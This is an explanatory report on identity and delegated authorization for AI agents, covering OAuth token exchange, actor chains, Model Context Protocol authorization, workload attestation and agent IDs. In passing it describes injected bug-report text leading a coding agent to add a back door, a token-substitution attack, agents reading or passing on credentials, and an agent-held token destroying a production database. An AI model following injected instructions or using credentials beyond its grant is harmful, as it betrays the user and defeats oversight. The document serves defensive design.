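### What the repository's log shows

Suppose the agent on the example machine pushes its fix for the failing test, and the developer's account is called `dana`. The code host's record of the push could then contain the following:

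| Log field | Agent uses Dana's own token | Agent uses a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Account | `dana` | `dana` |
| Acting party | Nothing | `coding-agent-41` |
| Action | Pushed a branch to `billing` | Pushed a branch to `billing` |

If the branch turns out to contain a back door, the log entry for Dana's own token doesn't show whether Dana, the agent, or a thief who copied the token pushed it. The delegated entry points to the agent's session. Using that separate identity, the code host could also block `coding-agent-41` without locking Dana out, or let the agent push branches but never merge them.

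This works only if the code host logs the actor. RFC 8693 defines how a token identifies the actor, but not what a service must log. A commit's AI co-author label is a poor substitute, because whoever makes the commit writes the label. If the delegated token is a bearer token, a thief who copies and uses it will appear in the log as the agent acting for Dana.

A token with narrow permissions can still impersonate a person. Jones and colleagues note that an issuer can limit impersonation by scope, by time, or to a single use. The fine-grained GitHub token that lets the agent write to one repository still presents the agent as Dana. Impersonation has one advantage, since it works with services that don't distinguish an actor from the person it acts for.

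### OAuth and token exchange

With OAuth 2.0, people don't have to share their passwords with applications. The IETF's *WG Review*, a notice about the group that maintains OAuth, gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose users want a separate website to print their private pictures. The printing site sends the user's browser to the photo site's authorization server. The user logs in and approves the request, and the browser returns to the printing site with a short-lived code. The printing site exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents whenever it fetches a picture.

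An ordinary OAuth token doesn't necessarily identify a delegate, even though the IETF calls OAuth a delegation protocol. The token may include a client identifier for the application that requested it. The code host could use that identifier to determine which coding product a request came through, but not which of the product's many agent sessions sent it.

Token exchange can add the agent's name. In the example, it would work as follows:

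1. Dana logs in, and the host process receives a token that identifies Dana. This is the subject token.
2. The host process obtains another token that identifies the agent's session. This is the actor token.
3. The host process proves its own identity to the authorization server and sends it both tokens, along with the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
4. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. The subject token can include a `may_act` field that names a permitted actor.
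5. If its policy allows the request, the server issues a new token that names both parties.

Decoded, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example-company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-41" },
  "aud": "https://api.codehost.example",
  "scope": "billing:push billing:open_pull_request",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

`sub` is the user, `act` is the agent acting for them, and `iss` is the server that issued the token. When the agent presents the token, the code host verifies the issuer's signature and checks that it trusts this issuer. It checks that `aud` names the code host and that the `exp` time, 10:00 UTC on December 5, 2026, has not passed. It then checks that the scope covers the request and that Dana has access to the repository. Finally, it can apply any rules it has for this agent.

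A company can use token exchange and still get impersonation. The actor token is optional, and without it the new token can name only Dana. Even when the host process sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether to name the actor in the new token. A company that wants delegation should therefore decode a test token and look for the `act` field.

The exchange also leaves the original tokens valid. If the agent can read a file containing the subject token, it may be able to exchange that token for a broader one than the host process requested. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. The host process should therefore do the exchange outside the agent's execution environment and pass in at most the result.

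### When the agent hires another agent

Suppose the coding agent asks a second agent to check the fix for security flaws, and this reviewer needs to read the repository. The reviewer's host process exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the authorization server places the coding agent's entry inside the reviewer's:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "security-reviewer-9",
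    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-41" }
  },
  "scope": "billing:read"
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and each nested one names the actor before it. Under RFC 8693, a service that makes an access decision must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the code host had banned `coding-agent-41`, it could not refuse this request just because that agent is listed as an earlier actor. The company would have to enforce the ban earlier, when the authorization server decides whether to issue the reviewer's token.

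The rule is sensible because the history is weak evidence. The authorization server signs the token, but neither agent signs anything. The signature proves that the server wrote this list of names, but not that the coding agent delegated work to the reviewer, because the server can verify only which tokens somebody presented.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes an attack disclosed to the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026. Suppose a compromised program holds Dana's token from the billing task and an actor token for an agent that a colleague uses for payroll. Both tokens are genuine. RFC 8693 requires the server to validate each token but not to check that they belong together, so the server may issue a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. A `may_act` field that named the coding agent would prevent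 this combination. But the field is optional, and it names a party rather than a task, so it would not stop someone from combining tokens from two of Dana's tasks that used the same agent.

RFC 8693 also doesn't require each new token in a chain to be narrower than the one before. It treats every exchange as a one-time event, so revoking Dana's original token doesn't automatically revoke the reviewer's. Unless the company builds a way to pass revocations along, the reviewer can keep using its token until it expires.

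A group of agents can also have too much authority even if each member has little. Song (2026), in *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab*, points out that when a server authorizes each agent separately, nothing limits what the group can do. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records and another to post public comments. Both permissions may be reasonable, but if the agents can exchange messages, they can publish the records. Song proposes that a leading agent request the tokens for the whole group before the task begins, so that the server can consider their permissions together.

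### A delegation that the user signs

A service that receives the tokens described so far must trust the authorization server's claim that Dana delegated something. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding the user's own signature. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action.

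Their design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that tells an application who has logged in. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there, though the agent's vendor could do this automatically. The agent then works with three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that identity providers already issue when someone logs in.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
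- The delegation token authorizes the agent to act for the user. It states limits and an expiry, and refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each. The user signs it.

The hashes would prevent the payroll substitution, because the payroll agent's token would not match the one that Dana's delegation refers to.

South and colleagues use a medical example to show the value of telling a service about an agent's limitations. A physician uses an agent to get diagnostic recommendations from a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in as the physician, so the portal gives it the complete patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limitations, it could have requested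 that a person review the video. The example involves no theft or misuse, so impersonation can do harm even without a security failure.

As with proof of possession, the signature's security depends on how well the signing key is protected. An agent that can use the key, even without being able to read it, can sign its own delegations. The key should therefore be kept in hardware or on another device, and the person should see what they are signing.

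South and colleagues recommend setting permissions as fixed, machine-readable limits on resources, such as files and databases, because plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to enforce. A user could still write the request in plain language. In their example, the user asks for access to the "projectAlpha" directories but not to financial folders. A language model translates this into a formal policy that explicitly denies access to `financials2023`, and the user reviews the result.

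The same method applies when one agent delegates a task to another. For example, a project management agent called Alice requests financial data from an accounting agent called Bob and passes on the user's restrictions. Bob replies with a precise interpretation of them, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or Alice approves it. Alice's approval gives little protection if hostile text has compromised Alice, so it is safer for the user to approve access to anything sensitive.

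South and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the design. Users might have to log in separately to every service the agent needs. An agent could skip these logins by presenting its tokens directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the tokens are current. Identity providers could also track which services each person's agents use. Using a different identifier for each service would reduce this tracking but add complexity. The researchers suggest that verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed statements that a holder can present without involving a central provider, might be simpler and more private. However, developers would have to rebuild support for refresh and revocation, which OpenID Connect already has.

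The objections to translating permissions are more serious for coding agents. The reviewer may miss a subtle error in a long policy, and hostile text might persuade the model to write a broader one. A policy can also go out of date. If the company creates a folder called `financials2027` next month, a rule that denies only `financials2023` won't cover it. A policy that lists what the agent may open, and denies everything else, avoids this failure. South and colleagues argue from examples and don't test how often translations go wrong. Noyan's experiment, however, suggests that models often make mistakes when they predict permissions.

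### The Model Context Protocol's rules

When South and colleagues wrote, they considered the Model Context Protocol too limited for delegation, because it offered optional access controls without broader identity management. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the revision of July 28, now contains detailed rules based on OAuth. In this protocol the agent's software acts as a client, and each tool or data source sits behind a server. Authorization is still optional, but software that supports it over the web should follow these steps:

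1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find its authorization server, and preferably which scopes the request needs.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens the user's browser. Its request must name the server it wants to reach.
3. The user approves, and the client trades the resulting code for a token.
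4. The client includes the token in every request, and the server checks that the token was issued for it.

The last check guards against authorization servers that ignore resource indicators and issue unrestricted tokens. A server that follows the protocol must reject any token that doesn't name it as the audience, so a request with an unrestricted token fails.

Servers also must not accept tokens meant for another service or pass on the tokens they receive. For example, if a server for an issue tracker has to fetch code from the code host, it must obtain a separate token instead of forwarding the agent's. Without this rule, the issue tracker could become a confused deputy, and the code host would have trouble telling the tracker's requests from the agent's.

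If an agent later needs more access, the server names the missing scope, and the client can ask the user for it. The protocol recommends that the client request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. If the client follows this advice, permissions accumulate. For example, an agent that starts with permission to read files, and needs to change one file an hour later, can then do both for the rest of the session. To prevent this, the client could discard the broader token after the change and return to the narrower one, if that has not expired.

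These rules don't require the token to name an agent as the actor, so a company can follow all of them and still have a log that shows only the user.

The authorization rules also don't apply to servers that run as local programs on the user's machine. These servers should instead "retrieve credentials from the environment", which in practice often means an environment variable or a file. This is convenient for developers, but it puts the secret where a coding agent's commands may be able to read it. A company that follows the authorization rules for remote tools may still expose the keys for its local tools.

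### Access between a company's applications

An employee who connects an agent to a dozen tools may face a dozen consent screens. Carleton (2026) names repeated consent prompts as one of companies' biggest complaints about the protocol in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. The extension Carleton announced lets a company make these decisions centrally, through the identity provider its employees already use to log in.

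It relies on a design by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. Their example is a company whose wiki needs data from its chat service:

1. An employee logs in to the wiki through the company's identity provider, which gives the wiki a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The wiki sends this identity assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the chat service.
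3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed grant addressed to the chat service's authorization server.
4. The wiki presents the grant there and receives an access token for the chat service.

The employee never sees a consent screen for the chat service. The chat service's authorization server can still narrow or refuse the access. The company gains oversight that it lacks in the ordinary OAuth flow, where the two applications connect directly without going through the identity provider.

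The grant is less suitable for an agent on a laptop. Parecki and colleagues recommend it only for confidential clients, meaning applications that can keep a secret. A program whose files the agent can read can't reliably do that. The draft advises other clients to use the ordinary flow, in which the user approves the request. According to Model Context Protocol's launch announcement, Anthropic has implemented the extension in a layer shared by Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. A company that turns it on for Claude Code should therefore find out where that layer keeps the client's secret.

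The draft also lets a client send an actor token, but it doesn't define how the identity provider should check the token or whether the grant should name the actor. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could pair a genuine user's assertion with an unrelated actor token, which resembles the attack on RFC 8693. They add that identifying the application that made a request is not a substitute for identifying the actor. Until these rules are defined, a request for the chat service's data may identify the wiki and the employee but not the agent in the wiki that made it.

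Companies are adopting the grant anyway. Okta was the first identity provider to support the Model Context Protocol extension, and Asana, Figma and Linear were among the first tools. Atlassian says its support, which is in private beta, lets an administrator approve a client such as Claude for everyone, though Atlassian still issues its own limited tokens. The protocol's maintainers declared the extension stable in June 2026, but the grant itself is still an IETF draft.

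### What the competing drafts add

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. The draft has no official standing and lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. A working group may adopt a draft, revise it and send it for approval and publication as an RFC. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth working group alone. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records a participant in the group's June meeting complaining that there was too much for one person to read.

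The group intends to address authorization for agents that work on behalf of users, including agents that act across several organizations, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* page. The most relevant drafts address different gaps.

**User consent to a named agent.** An ordinary consent screen names the application. An individual draft on agents acting on behalf of users would have added the agent's name to the request the user approves, and required the agent's own token before the server issued access. Sweeney notes that this protects only the first step of a chain, and that the draft expired in February 2026.

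*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would let a client make narrower tokens without contacting the authorization server, much as the holder of a macaroon can. The server issues a delegation token that includes the client's public key. The client writes a narrower token, attaches the delegation token and signs the result with its private key. The service checks both signatures and checks that the narrower token doesn't exceed the delegation token.

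This reduces traffic and hides the tokens' recipients from the authorization server. But the server has no record of the tokens, so investigators depend on the client's logs. The weaker tokens share the original's subject and identifier, and the draft defines no field for the recipient's name. If the client's key leaks, the company may have to revoke the delegation token and everything made from it. The key has to stay out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could read it could give itself everything the delegation token allows.

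*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines six ways to preserve the chain of actors through successive token exchanges. They differ in how much of the chain each recipient can see and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Visibility matters to companies that don't want to reveal their internal agents to outsiders. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to describe actors in different kinds of tokens, including what type of entity each actor is. The examples in RFC 8693 identify actors only by an email or web address, which doesn't show whether an actor is a person, an ordinary program or an AI.

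Sweeney's protocol combines a broker with a stricter delegation chain. A delegation server keeps the real credentials and issues the agent a token that works only through that server. Each time one agent delegates to another, the server checks that the new permissions are narrower and signs a receipt that names both agents and both tokens. Someone can then trace the chain back to the user's original consent without trusting the agents in between. A revoked token must stop working within one second, and everything derived from it within five. The drawback is that every step depends on the server, whereas Li and colleagues' tokens can work without contacting one.

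Sweeney's draft is also a useful guide to competing proposals, though it emphasizes the gaps that its own protocol fills. It identifies a disagreement with Zhu's draft over agents that work while the user is offline. Zhu would give these agents delegated refresh tokens. Sweeney would keep all refresh tokens on the server and give agents tokens that last 15 minutes by default and an hour at most. Sweeney's approach is safer for an agent that can read its environment, because it leaves no refresh token there to steal.

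**Crossing organizations.** An authorization server at one company normally has no reason to trust tokens from another. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client can exchange a token at its own organization for a signed grant, then exchange that grant for an access token at the other organization. The identity-assertion grant, a specialized version of this method, carries the user's identity to the other organization but, as Sweeney points out, doesn't restrict what each step may do.

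| Draft | Gap it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of-user draft | Consent to a named agent | Individual draft, expired in February |
| Li and colleagues | Narrowing by the client | Individual draft, due to expire September 3 unless renewed |
| McGuinness | Describing actors consistently | Individual draft, due to expire November 1 unless renewed |
| Prasad and colleagues | Preserving and checking chains | Individual draft, expires December 17 |
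| Song | Total authority of a group of agents | Individual draft, expires December 31 |
| Sweeney | Narrowing, proof and revocation along a chain | Individual draft, expires January 29, 2027 |
| Parecki and colleagues | Access between a company's applications | Working-group draft, due to expire November 22 unless renewed |
| Campbell, Parecki and colleagues | Crossing organizations | Working-group document, approved for publication |

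A company that needs delegation now can use RFC 8693 within its own systems and, for delegation between organizations, plan for the method that Campbell, Parecki and colleagues describe. Building on any of the individual drafts is risky because the working group may not adopt it, and the company's suppliers may not support it without adoption.

### Can early consent cover what nobody foresaw?

All these designs trace an agent's authority back to a person's approval. Suppose Dana approves an agent's access to the billing repository, and half an hour later the agent does something Dana did not foresee. The token is valid and names both Dana and the agent, but it is not clear that Dana authorized the action.

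Dana sometimes did authorize edits without foreseeing them, because nobody can list every edit that a bug fix will involve. People often authorize acts they can't foresee. A company that gives an employee a payment card with a $500 limit doesn't know what the employee will buy, but it knows roughly the worst that can happen. Similarly, Dana can agree in advance to let the agent push unexpected edits to an unprotected branch if another person has to review them before they reach customers.

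The token used to destroy PocketOS's database fails this test. Railway received a valid credential, but nobody at PocketOS had knowingly accepted the risk that it could delete storage volumes. A more detailed consent screen might have revealed the danger, while a token that named the agent as actor would only have made it easier to find out afterward what had happened.

Injected text causes a different problem. Dana agreed to an agent that follows Dana's instructions. If the agent instead follows a comment in the bug report and adds a back door, its request still carries the same subject, actor and scope. No field in the token records whose instructions the agent was following, and the agent would be an unreliable source for this.

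Asking the user for consent again during the task helps in some cases. Sweeney's protocol requires new consent when an agent requests broader permissions, the grant has expired, a different organization starts running the agent, or a security event prompts a review. It doesn't require new consent when an agent uses an existing permission in a way the user didn't expect, or when the model changes, even though the new model may behave quite differently from the one the user approved.

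Limits on totals can make advance consent safer. Suppose Dana lets two agents spend $100 between them on test servers. If both check the balance at the same moment, see $100 and spend $80 each, they will spend $160. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that prevents this overspending by reserving the amount before it issues a credential for a single transaction. The second agent's request would fail because only $20 remained. The protocol also checks at each use whether the authority behind the credential is still valid, so a purchase at 10:05 would fail if Dana had withdrawn her approval at 10:00.

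Under the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, a company's IT or security team sets the access policy instead of each employee, which moves consent further from the task. That team probably understands the company's data better than an employee who clicks through a dozen consent screens. But it approves access for many people at once and knows nothing about any particular task, so its approval is reasonable for letting an agent read project pages and much less reasonable for letting it delete them.

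An irreversible action needs approval at the point when the agent can state exactly what it intends to do. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for common cases and prompts for rare or sensitive ones. The user doesn't need to be at the keyboard, because Sweeney's protocol uses an existing OpenID standard to send the request to the user's phone while the agent waits. Someone at PocketOS could have correctly answered "Delete the production volume and its backups?" even without knowing what the token allowed.

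## What an agent's identity should consist of

The delegated token for the billing repair named its actor as `coding-agent-41`. That name could refer to several things, and which one it refers to affects what people can learn from a log, what a service can block and when the name should change.

An agent's identity needs both a name and a credential that shows the presenter is entitled to that name, because any program can claim a name. It usually also includes other facts that the issuer vouches for, such as who operates the agent.

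### Five things the name could refer to

The name might refer to a model, the software around the model, one running instance, the organization that operates it or the person it serves. Four awkward cases show how these differ:

- Dana runs two copies of the agent at once, and one of them deletes a branch.
- The provider updates the model in the middle of a task.
- The agent starts a sub-agent that finishes its work in ten seconds.
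- Hostile text in a bug report takes over the agent's context.

| What the name refers to | Two copies | Model update | Ten-second sub-agent | Hostile takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same name | Name changes | Same name, unless it uses another model | No change |
| Software around the model | Same name | No change | Same name | No change |
| Running instance | Different names | No change | New name | No change |
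| Operating organization | Same name | No change | Same name | No change |
| Person served | Same name | No change | Same name | No change |

The model's name is the least precise way to identify an agent, since all of the provider's customers share it. The operator's name tells an outsider whom to contact but covers all of the company's agents. An agent that gives only its user's name is impersonating that user, and some agents don't serve just one person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that an agent in a shared chat channel may work for people with different permissions, and that no popular protocol supports this.

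Naming the instance distinguishes the two copies and gives the sub-agent its own name. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by its user and interaction history, so it is roughly one chat session. The paper uses this definition because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

Sessions are easy to copy and combine, so their IDs need further rules. If a user reloads a saved session, Chan and colleagues suggest keeping its ID, because earlier incidents may help explain its behavior. If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. A system that combines two sessions gets a new ID that links to both.

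A model update is harder to handle. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The system part changes with the model, so others can tell that the agent may now behave differently. But if the model changed during Dana's task, the log would contain two names for one session, and an investigator would have to know that they belong together. It seems better to keep the same name and record the model separately, with the time of the change.

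### An agent as a workload

Companies have for years issued identities to workloads, which are pieces of running software such as web servers or nightly backup jobs. In their IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a workload too, so existing standards cover most of what it needs. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, most of which sell identity or access products. A member of the group writes in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has "an assembly gap", not a gap in its standards.

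The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The draft now has a new name, but it is not an approved standard.

The draft defines the agent as the program that repeatedly calls a model and outside tools until the task ends. On the example machine, that program is the host process. The model is one of the services it calls, so the identity belongs to the program, and the draft forbids giving the model access to any of the credentials. Keeping the credentials from the model is harder with a coding agent, because its shell commands may be able to read them and return them to the model.

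The draft arranges identity in layers, each of which depends on those below it. From the bottom up, they would work as follows for the coding agent:

1. The company gives the agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists.
2. A credential ties a cryptographic key to the identifier, so the agent can prove that the identifier is its own. The credential must have an expiry time.
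3. A provisioning system checks the agent's software and surroundings, then issues the credential and renews it automatically. The results of the checks can affect whether it issues a credential at all and how long the credential lasts.
4. The agent authenticates to the code host, either through mutual TLS or by signing each request. Only the signature on a request survives a proxy that decrypts the traffic.
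5. The code host decides what the agent may do, normally with the help of an OAuth token. The token names the agent as the client and, if the agent is acting for Dana, names Dana as the subject.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because a key works for anyone who has it, doesn't identify its user, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. Identification is less of a problem if each agent has its own key, since the service can then log which key made each request, but the other problems remain. If an older service doesn't accept an agent's main credential, their draft lets the agent exchange it for one the service does accept.

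### How SPIFFE issues an identity

The draft's main example of an identifier comes from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a set of standards for workload identity. A SPIFFE ID resembles a web address:

`spiffe://example-company.example/agent/coding-agent-41`

The first part after `spiffe://` is the trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on the same issuer. The rest names the workload.

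SPIRE, the best-known software for issuing SPIFFE identities, avoids the need for a stored password through attestation, which means collecting evidence about the machine and process that request an identity. It works roughly as follows:

1. An administrator registers a rule. For example, a process may have this ID if it runs from the agent's program file, under the account `agent-runner`, on one of the company's build machines.
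2. A helper program on each machine sends a central server evidence of which machine it is on, such as a document with the cloud provider's signature. The server verifies the evidence and gives the helper its own identity.
3. The agent's host process connects to the helper through a local socket and asks for an identity, without presenting a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the socket, which account it runs under and which program file it came from.
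5. If the answers match the rule, the helper provides a short-lived certificate and its private key, or a short-lived signed token. It supplies a replacement before the old one expires.

An agent's ID is only as specific as the rule that assigns it. AgentWeave's *Identity & SPIFFE*, documentation for a small open-source project, recommends building IDs from the agent's name and environment, such as "search" and "prod". Two copies of the production search agent would then share an ID, so it would identify the software but not the instance.

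### What attestation leaves out

Attestation can establish which software is running, where and under which account, but not whether the model is following its user's instructions. If hostile text causes the coding agent to add a back door, the program file, account and machine stay the same, so SPIRE still renews the certificate on schedule.

If the model runs on a provider's servers, evidence from the agent's machine covers only the program that calls the model, so it can't establish which model is choosing the actions.

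South points out that an ordinary workload's identity confirms what it is, but an agent's behavior also matters. South recommends adding the model, version and capabilities to the identity so that services can judge the risk. A service could then refuse a model with a known weakness, but a hijacked agent would still present the same details. Kasselman and colleagues let the provisioning system take the agent's "operational state" into account, so a monitor that detected signs of a takeover could block the next credential renewal, though an attack that needs only one request would be over by then.

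Attestation can also fail to distinguish the agent from other programs on its machine. According to Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*, any process on a Google Cloud virtual machine can get the token that identifies the machine's service account. SPIRE's rules can be narrower, but a rule that checks only the account a program runs under would accept any shell command the agent runs. A rule that also checks the program file would reject most commands. However, a command might launch a second copy of the agent's program, which would pass.

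An agent that can read its own identity document can also pass it on. Passing on a certificate is dangerous only if the agent can also read the private key, but SPIFFE has a token format that works as a bearer credential, which anyone holding it can use. The attackers who published the malicious TanStack releases used a stolen identity token in much the same way.

An agent that can't copy its credential can still lend its identity by carrying out another agent's requests. Chan and colleagues compare this to buying alcohol for a minor and consider it difficult to prevent.

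### Identifying an agent to outsiders

Workload identity is most useful when the service already trusts the issuer. South notes that SPIFFE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure, which companies generally don't share with one another. A website that receives a request from an unfamiliar agent needs to know other things, such as who is responsible for the agent and whom to contact if it misbehaves.

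Chan, Kolt and colleagues designed their IDs for outsiders such as the sites an agent uses. They compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and spams several discussion sites. Each site can revoke the token it gave the agent, but the agent can move on to other sites. If every site receives the same ID, they can report it to the company that runs the agent, which can connect the reports and shut the agent down.

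IDs can also link a sub-agent to the agent that started it. An investigator who traced a scam call to a short-lived sub-agent could follow the link to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that internet addresses might lead to the same person, though more slowly. A scammer could also choose a provider that doesn't issue IDs, unless telephone companies required them.

To trust an ID, an outsider needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer created it, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that the issuer is trustworthy. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures identify the issuer. It is harder to detect when an agent presents a genuine ID that belongs to another agent, as happens when one agent passes its bearer token to another. Chan and colleagues leave open how to decide which issuers to trust.

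*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes identity binding, which links an agent to a legal entity such as a person or company. Agents are not legal entities, so anyone harmed by one needs someone else to hold responsible. Identity binding would help them find that person or company, much as a license plate helps identify a car's owner. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only under certain conditions, as internet providers do with customers' names in criminal investigations.

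The 2025 paper also proposes certificates for claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information. These could mislead people if nobody checks the claims. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. One study found that websites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

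### What to record besides a name

Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, proposes identifying each agent by a meaningless string that never changes. The issuer never gives the string to another agent, so a new agent can't inherit permissions that a service granted to a retired one. Other information, such as the agent's display name and team, goes in separate fields. Services must not base permissions on the wording of the identifier, so nobody can gain access just by putting "billing-admin" in an agent's name.

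The table combines the information these proposals call for with who could vouch for it.

| Information | Main use | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and permanent identifier | Finding everything one agent did | The issuer |
| Operating organization | Complaints and legal claims | An issuer that has checked the organization's legal identity |
| Responsible person or team | Getting the agent corrected or shut down | The operator |
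| Person served, if any | Checking delegated permissions | The system where that person logged in |
| Host software and version | Identifying known flaws | Attestation |
| Model and version | Judging how the agent may behave | The model provider, or else only the operator |
| Parent agent | Tracing sub-agents | The system that started the sub-agent |
| Past incidents | Deciding whether to deal with the agent | Whoever keeps the incident records |

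Most of this shouldn't be in every token, because each service that receives a token can usually read its contents. The token could contain the issuer and identifier, and the issuer could provide the other details to those entitled to them.

Details can also go out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, one of the documents they wanted IDs to link to. Some products record much less. AWS's examples of the information it keeps about each agent are a name, a resource identifier, login return addresses and the times of creation and last update, none of which identifies the model.

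### The case for a separate identity for each agent

The argument for giving every agent its own identity has four premises:

1. A company sometimes needs to find out which agent did something, or to stop one agent without stopping the others.
2. A service can distinguish two agents only if they present different identities.
3. Agents that share an identity also share its permissions, so each agent has every permission that any of them needs.
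4. Software can issue and withdraw identities cheaply enough for every agent to have one.

The incidents support the need to tell agents apart. At Hugging Face, the clusters shared a credential, which made it harder to trace where requests came from. Sharing a credential among agents would cause the same problem.

A service can't distinguish agents with identical credentials. If the company uses a credential broker, the broker can record which session made each request, even if it forwards all of them with the same token. Those records may be enough for an investigation, but the code host still can't block one agent without blocking the rest.

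Shared permissions are a serious problem, but giving each agent its own identity doesn't guarantee that its permissions will be narrow. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains how to grant a role to every agent in a project or organization with a single command. Google suggests doing this for common needs, such as logging and access to models, and granting access to sensitive data individually. An administrator in a hurry could instead grant all of these permissions to every agent.

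The most doubtful premise is that giving each agent its own credentials takes too much work. Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic, writes that the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorized to set up credentials at the services it will use. In practice, companies therefore use one credential for all their agents. Under Carleton's proposal, an administrator would configure each service once to trust the platform that hosts the company's agents. The platform would then sign a short-lived statement about each agent, which the agent would exchange for an access token. Services could then accept new agents without separate setup for each one.

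This would remove most of the setup work, but permissions would usually depend on properties such as the agent's team. The separate identity would serve mainly to trace or block an agent. The signed statement is also a bearer credential. Carleton describes the draft as exploratory, and its sections on authorization and attribution are still placeholders.

A sub-agent that runs for ten seconds could get an identity this way without anyone registering it, but it doesn't always need one. If it runs in its parent's execution environment, it can probably read the parent's credentials, so a separate identity would wrongly imply that the two are isolated from each other. Recording its work under the parent's session would be enough. A sub-agent that has different permissions or runs on a separate machine should have its own identity and a link to its parent. South suggests limiting some credentials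 to a fixed number of uses, which would suit a sub-agent that needs to make only three requests.

**Privacy and tracking.** An identifier that works across services helps advertisers as much as investigators. Chan and colleagues (2024) compare the risk to that of cookies that track people across websites. A long-running assistant's activity could reveal a lot about its user even if the ID never names them. The 2025 paper adds that attackers could use leaked activity records to find valuable targets and plant hostile text on the websites those targets' agents visit.

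Using a different identifier for each service would make tracking harder, but it would also stop discussion sites from recognizing when the same agent was spamming all of them. The issuer could keep a private list connecting the identifiers, though thieves or governments might then seek it. South points to cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has permission without revealing its identity, but integrating them with existing identity standards is difficult.

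This objection is weak for a coding agent in its company's own repositories, where the code host already records Dana's actions. It is much stronger for a personal assistant that shops and books medical appointments. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for consequential actions such as financial transactions and contacting people. They think services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how many requests those agents can make.

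**Too many identities.** Microsoft tells customers to expect "thousands, maybe millions" of agents, too many for people to oversee individually. It also warns that inactive agents can keep their access long after anyone needs them. Sharma and Sedai found that about half of the workload identities they observed were inactive, which suggests that companies already struggle with this.

Short-lived credentials are not enough, because an agent's identity and permissions remain after the last one expires. South therefore distinguishes revoking an agent's access from deleting its identity everywhere. In Carleton's draft, the platform stops signing statements for a permanently retired agent but has no way to tell services about the retirement.

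Sharing identities would shorten the list, but an administrator can't delete a shared identity while any agent still needs it. Having a large number of identities is therefore a better reason to delete them automatically than to share them.

### Google's and Microsoft's systems

Google and Microsoft both offer separate identities for agents, but they protect them differently. Google Cloud treats agent identities as a kind of workload identity, and so does AWS, according to its *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications*. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an account in the company's directory, based on a template called a blueprint.

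| | Google Cloud Agent Identity | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the identifier | The cloud resource that hosts the agent | Microsoft's directory, which generates it |
| Credentials | The agent's own certificate, valid for 24 hours and renewed automatically | None of its own; the blueprint obtains tokens for it |
| Initial access | Basic functions, such as its own logs, memory and model access | Limited permissions, including some from the blueprint |
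| People on record | The user, in logs of actions on that user's behalf | A sponsor who is accountable for the agent |
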